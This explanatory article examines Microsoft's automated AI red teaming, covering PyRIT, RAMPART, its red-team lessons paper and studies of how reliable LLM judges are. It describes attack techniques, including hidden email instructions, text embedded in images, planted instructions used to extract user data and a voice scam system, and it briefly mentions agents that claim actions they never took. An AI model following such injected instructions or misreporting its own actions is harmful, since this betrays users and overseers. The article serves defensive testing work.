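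The service reports an attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that the scorer judged successful. This rate depends on the attacks and the scorer as well as the product, so a team could lower it by choosing weaker attacks. Rubinlake notes that Microsoft's documentation warns of false positives and advises people to review the results before acting on them.

### RAMPART

RAMPART, which Microsoft released as open source on 20 May 2026, uses PyRIT while engineers are still building an agent. It lets them write safety tests that run whenever they change the code, whereas PyRIT mainly helps security researchers look for unknown failures in a finished system. Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026) credits Bashir Partovi as the project's leader and Lundeen as one of five contributors, but doesn't describe each person's work.

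Its most developed tests cover prompt injection through material that an agent reads, such as documents and emails. An engineer might give an email assistant a message with a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, then ask the assistant for a summary. The test fails if the assistant tries to forward anything. When a red team finds a new weakness, engineers can turn it into a permanent test that detects the weakness if a later change brings it back.

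Rubinlake advises against letting PyRIT's results automatically block a software release, because the scores vary between runs. Microsoft designed RAMPART's tests to block releases automatically, and two features make this more reasonable. RAMPART can check what an agent did, such as which tools it used, often with a simple rule instead of using a language model to score the result. It can also run the same test many times and require a minimum share of safe runs, which is 80% in Microsoft's example.

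More runs make it much less likely that an agent will pass by luck. Suppose an agent must behave safely in at least 80% of runs to pass, but its true rate is 70%. It has a 38% chance of passing with ten runs and under 2% with 100.

The threshold also matters, because an attacker can try more than once. An agent that is safe in exactly 80% of runs meets the standard in Microsoft's example, but an attacker with five independent attempts would have a 67% chance of succeeding at least once. A team would need a much higher threshold for an action such as forwarding private email.

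## What can automation not do, according to Microsoft's red-teaming record?

People still have to decide how safe an agent must be before it may forward private email, because that standard can't be set by running more tests. Microsoft's fullest account of what it leaves to people is a January 2025 paper by Bullwinkel and colleagues, which draws eight lessons from red teaming the company's products. By October 2024, the team had run more than 80 operations covering more than 100 products. Microsoft wrote in its summary for business leaders that red teaming "can't be automated entirely".

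The paper doesn't identify who ran which operation or wrote which lesson, so readers can't credit any particular part of it to Lundeen, one of its 26 authors.

### How the team describes an attack

The team breaks each attack down into the system, the actor, the techniques, the weakness and the impact. In the paper's example, the system is an assistant that summarises a user's email. The actor is a scammer, and the technique is to send an email with a hidden instruction to display a malicious link. The weakness is that language models struggle to tell instructions from the material they are reading. The impact might be stolen data or malware on the user's computer.

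The actor can also be an ordinary user. Microsoft's red team thinks harmful output is probably worse in that case than when an attacker has worked to get it.

The eight lessons, in brief, are:

1. Start from what the system can do and where people will use it.
2. Attackers rarely need advanced mathematics.
3. Red teaming is different from running a safety benchmark.
4. Automation helps a team cover more risks.
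5. Human judgement is crucial.
6. Harmful content is common but hard to measure.
7. Language models worsen existing security risks and add new ones.
8. Nobody will ever finish securing AI systems.

### What the team leaves to people

Bullwinkel and colleagues advise teams to work backwards from possible harm rather than use PyRIT to run every attack they have on every product. A small model may not understand Base64, so attacks encoded that way would waste effort. A given model also poses more risk when it summarises patient records than when it helps someone write stories, and a team can't see that difference from attack results alone.

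Attacks that use gradients, which measure how small changes to an input would alter a model's output, take a lot of computing and usually require full access to the model. The team's second lesson was that simple methods often worked as well or better. For example, one model that could read images usually refused illegal requests typed as text, but often complied when testers wrote the instructions on a picture.

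Software can easily repeat a trick like that once someone has thought of it. Another operation, in which testers wrote the prompts by hand, would have been harder to automate because each step depended on understanding how the whole application fitted together. The testers first used prompts in a language with little training data to discover the application's internal functions. They then planted instructions in outside material so that the application would write a script calling those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data.

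The third lesson distinguishes red teaming from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tests that make it easy to compare models. A benchmark can only measure harms that its makers had already thought of. PyRIT has a similar limit because it needs an objective, and somebody has to notice a new kind of harm before writing an objective for it.

Within those limits the authors are enthusiastic about automation. They credit PyRIT with moving the team away from fully manual testing, and say it helps them cover more risks and estimate how often a failure occurs. But they want people to stay involved, especially for three kinds of judgement:

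- **Expertise.** The authors found model-based scoring good enough for simple tasks such as spotting hate speech, but less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons of mass destruction. In several operations they had to call in specialists.
- **Culture.** The team tested Microsoft's Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English. Safety training done only in English carried over surprisingly well, but the authors don't know whether this holds for languages with less training data. What counts as harmful also varies between cultures, so translating the prompts isn't enough.
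- **Emotion.** Testers have played users who were bereaved or considering self-harm, to see how a chatbot responds. The team is writing guidelines for such tests with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine.

The paper bases these points on experience rather than experiments. The claim that only people can assess the full range of human interactions with AI is a judgement by practitioners, and models could well get better at recognising distress.

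### A scam system and an old server flaw

Two of the paper's five case studies show how people and software divide the work. Neither mentions PyRIT, so they aren't evidence of what PyRIT can find.

In the first, the team asked whether a leading language model could talk people into risky behaviour. Testers wrote a prompt that assured the model nobody would be harmed and described persuasion tactics. They then connected the model to software that turned its text into speech and the victim's speech into text, creating a scam system that could hold a spoken conversation without a human scammer.

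The scam ran automatically, but people chose the harm, wrote the prompt and connected the parts. Bullwinkel and colleagues call it a proof of concept and give no figure for how many people it would fool. Automation could help at the next stage by running thousands of simulated conversations to see which tactics the model will use.

In the second case, an AI application for processing video used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video-processing program. That version was vulnerable to server-side request forgery, which lets an attacker make a server send requests that the attacker could not send directly. An attacker might have been able to reach internal resources and gain extra privileges by uploading a specially made video file. The developers updated FFmpeg and cut it off from the network.

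This is another confused deputy problem, like the one in Lundeen's 2013 talk, but the misused authority belongs to the server instead of the browser. The fault was not in the language model, so a tool that only sent it prompts and scored its replies could run for weeks without finding the problem. But a conventional security scanner might have detected the outdated program, and the testers did begin by scanning the application's services. The case is stronger evidence that red teams should look beyond the model than that automation has a general limit.

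### What large test runs can find

Two illustrations with invented rates show what automation adds and where it creates new work.

A person who stops after ten attempts has only about a 10% chance of seeing a failure that occurs 1% of the time, while software can easily make the 300 or so attempts needed for a 95% chance. But if the failure occurs once in 10,000 attempts, 300 attempts will reveal it only 3% of the time. If the model is vulnerable only to instructions written on pictures, text prompts won't reveal that weakness, however many the software sends.

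Suppose a test produces 5,000 responses, of which 50 are real failures, and a scorer catches 90% of the failures but wrongly flags 5% of the other responses. It will flag about 293 responses, of which only 45 are real failures. A team that counted every flag as a failure would report a failure rate of almost 6%, when the real rate is 1%.

The scorer is still useful, because people can check 293 responses instead of 5,000 and miss only five real failures. A less accurate scorer saves much less work. On Talk Python in August 2025, Roman Lutz said "the last thing you want is something like an 80% accurate score", because someone then has to check everything by hand. If the scorer in this example were right 80% of the time on both kinds of response, it would flag 1,030 responses, 990 of them false alarms.

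### How reliable are language models as judges?

The best automated judges do much better than 80% on some tests. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six of them on 730 responses that people had already labelled. JADES, which did best, splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. It agreed with the human labels on 92% of one dataset and 95% of the other. It wrongly flagged 6% and 4% of the failed attacks as successful, close to the 5% false-alarm rate in the illustration. JADES's developers created one of the datasets, but JADES also came first on the other.

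A judge with high accuracy can still raise many false alarms. On the second dataset, which excludes outright refusals, the JailbreakBench judge was 85.5% accurate, but only 65% of the responses it flagged were real successes.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 responses that one automated judge had flagged as harmful. People rated only 1,437 of them (22%) harmful, though the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless. Four other automated judges scored a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, and on average they did little better than chance.

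Part of the gap between these studies probably comes from the choice of responses. One judge had already marked every response in the second study as a success, which left few easy cases. The study is therefore a poor guide to accuracy on ordinary replies, but it shows how judges can go wrong when an attack keeps trying until one of its responses is marked a success. One such attack, Best-of-N, makes up to 10,000 attempts at a request. In one comparison it looked like the most successful attack, but it came last once the researchers corrected for false alarms.

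PyRIT's multi-turn attacks also stop when the scorer returns "true", so they may have the same problem. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged responses for each request before concluding that an attack works. Combining judges helped little, because they tended to make the same mistakes.

Some disagreements are about what counts as harm. In *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026), Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 23 gave no definition of harmfulness and only five developed their own. They then ran eight automated judges on the same 1,040 responses from two models. The attack success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the judge and the model. A human annotator put it at 4.2% for one model and 5.0% for the other.

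All eight judges agreed on 928 of the responses. The other 112 included 39 of the 48 that the annotator considered real successes, so the judges disagreed on most of the responses that red teaming is meant to find. Some disagreements came from plain errors, such as flagging a refusal because it mentioned a bomb. Others came from different standards, for instance when a model asked for fake news wrote an absurd story about pirates demanding someone's underwear. The human labels came from only one annotator, so they are a reference point rather than ground truth.

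Automated judging can also be less reliable in specialist subjects. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a set of three automated judges agreed with human labels on 89% of 600 jailbreak attempts. But the judges missed 33% of the successful attacks in biology, compared with 11.4% in cybersecurity, the lowest rate of any subject. These results fit Microsoft's warning about biology better than its warning about cybersecurity. The human labellers weren't subject experts, so a biologist might have disagreed with both the labellers and the judges.

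### Do automated attacks beat human ones?

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest comparison, covering 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges, such as making a language model reveal a secret. Users solved a challenge 69.5% of the time when they automated at least some of their attempts, compared with 47.6% when they worked entirely by hand.

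Much of automation's advantage seems to come from persistence. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, while manual ones averaged eight. One program extracted a secret from a database on its 614th try. But a person solved another challenge in 12 tries by turning the request into a riddle. Successful manual attacks were also faster, taking a median of 1.5 minutes compared with 11.6 for automated ones, partly because people rarely automate easy challenges.

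The study doesn't show that automation caused the higher success rate. Users chose their own methods, and those who wrote scripts may have been more skilled or determined. The researchers also had to infer who was using automation from things like the number and timing of requests. They work for Dreadnode, which runs the challenge platform and sells red-teaming tools. Each challenge had a definite solution, so the results provide little evidence about harms that are difficult to score.

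Mulla and colleagues recommend letting people find promising ideas and software explore the variations. That is sensible, but their figures don't directly support it. Purely automated efforts succeeded 76.9% of the time, compared with 63.1% for those mixing manual and automated sessions. The mixed efforts may have done worse because people turned to automation on challenges they had already failed by hand.

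*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) adds two reasons to be cautious about all such comparisons. Open competitions attract many beginners, so the average entrant doesn't represent a skilled attacker. Automated attempts also cost far less than human ones, so comparing success per attempt can make automation look worse than it is.

There is better support for the idea that people and software find different things. According to *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025), people often miss strange-looking inputs that automated methods find by using a model's internals. People also discovered some strategies that automated methods had not, such as multi-turn attacks and rephrasing a request in the past tense, and these worked on many models. Attacker models have improved a lot since then, so automated methods may not keep missing such strategies.

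### Objections to the record and the tool

Microsoft tested its own products and chose which cases to publish. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't report how many failures the team found, how many of them PyRIT found, or how people and PyRIT compared on the same product. Readers therefore have to take the claims about speed and coverage largely on trust, as with the earlier Copilot exercise. The warnings about automation are somewhat more credible, because Microsoft sells a service based on PyRIT and has little to gain from understating what PyRIT can do. The outside studies of automated judges also support these warnings.

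Another objection is that an open-source attack tool helps attackers as well as defenders. The PyRIT paper acknowledges that PyRIT can jailbreak a model automatically with the help of an uncensored version of a powerful model, but argues that releasing it lets other organisations find weaknesses in their own systems. Lutz said on Talk Python that Microsoft keeps in-house its own attacker model, which it has trained not to refuse harmful requests.

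Keeping that model private probably protects less than it once did. Mu's study used a publicly available uncensored model as its judge, and an attacker could find one too. PyRIT also packages many methods that researchers have already published, so its main benefit to an attacker is convenience, which is real but hard to measure.

A third criticism is about AI agents. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026), a joint project with OWASP's AI Exchange, rated PyRIT's coverage at over 95% for core red-teaming tasks but 40% for checking the behaviour of a whole agent. PyRIT could test what an agent wrote about using a tool, but could not observe whether the agent had used it. It also could not track an agent's internal state or test several agents working together.

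This matters because an agent might refuse a request in its reply and carry it out anyway, or claim to have deleted a file it never touched. The alliance also found PyRIT hard for beginners. It noted that users must spend time finding an attacker model that doesn't refuse, so Microsoft's decision to keep its own model private makes defenders' work harder.

The percentages measure how well PyRIT's features match a list of requirements, not how many failures it finds. The evaluation used GPT-4 and older PyRIT components, and was published before PyRIT 1.0. RAMPART fills part of the gap because it can check an agent's tool use, but it is a separate tool that engineers have to build into their own tests.

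### How Microsoft uses people now

On Talk Python, Tori Westerhoff, who leads the AI Red Team's operations, described the usual order of work. Testers begin by guessing where a new model may be weak, based on similar models they have seen. PyRIT tries the relevant attacks across thousands of prompts, and people then concentrate on the weak spots. If they invent a technique that works reliably, the engineers add it to PyRIT so the testers can look for the next one.

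A test for violent or abusive content can produce hundreds of thousands of responses, and Westerhoff said PyRIT helps team members avoid seeing all of them. But she added that people are still heavily involved, because scoring is hard and many cases are not clear-cut. Lutz called scoring arguably one of the hardest problems in automated red teaming.

The team has also looked for a wider range of people. Its members speak 17 languages, according to *An inside look at Microsoft's AI Red Team* (Siva Kumar, 2025). In July 2026, Siva Kumar announced an External Red Team Alliance in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026). Microsoft acknowledged that no single internal team could supply all the specialist, linguistic and regional knowledge that testing now requires.

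Through the alliance, Microsoft has given unrestricted funding to 18 university labs on six continents. The University of Washington received $25,000, according to Pistorius (2026). If every lab received the same amount, the total would be $450,000, a small sum for a company of Microsoft's size. The alliance also includes a network of outside specialists who can join the AI Red Team's tests when the team lacks the necessary language, local knowledge or technical expertise.
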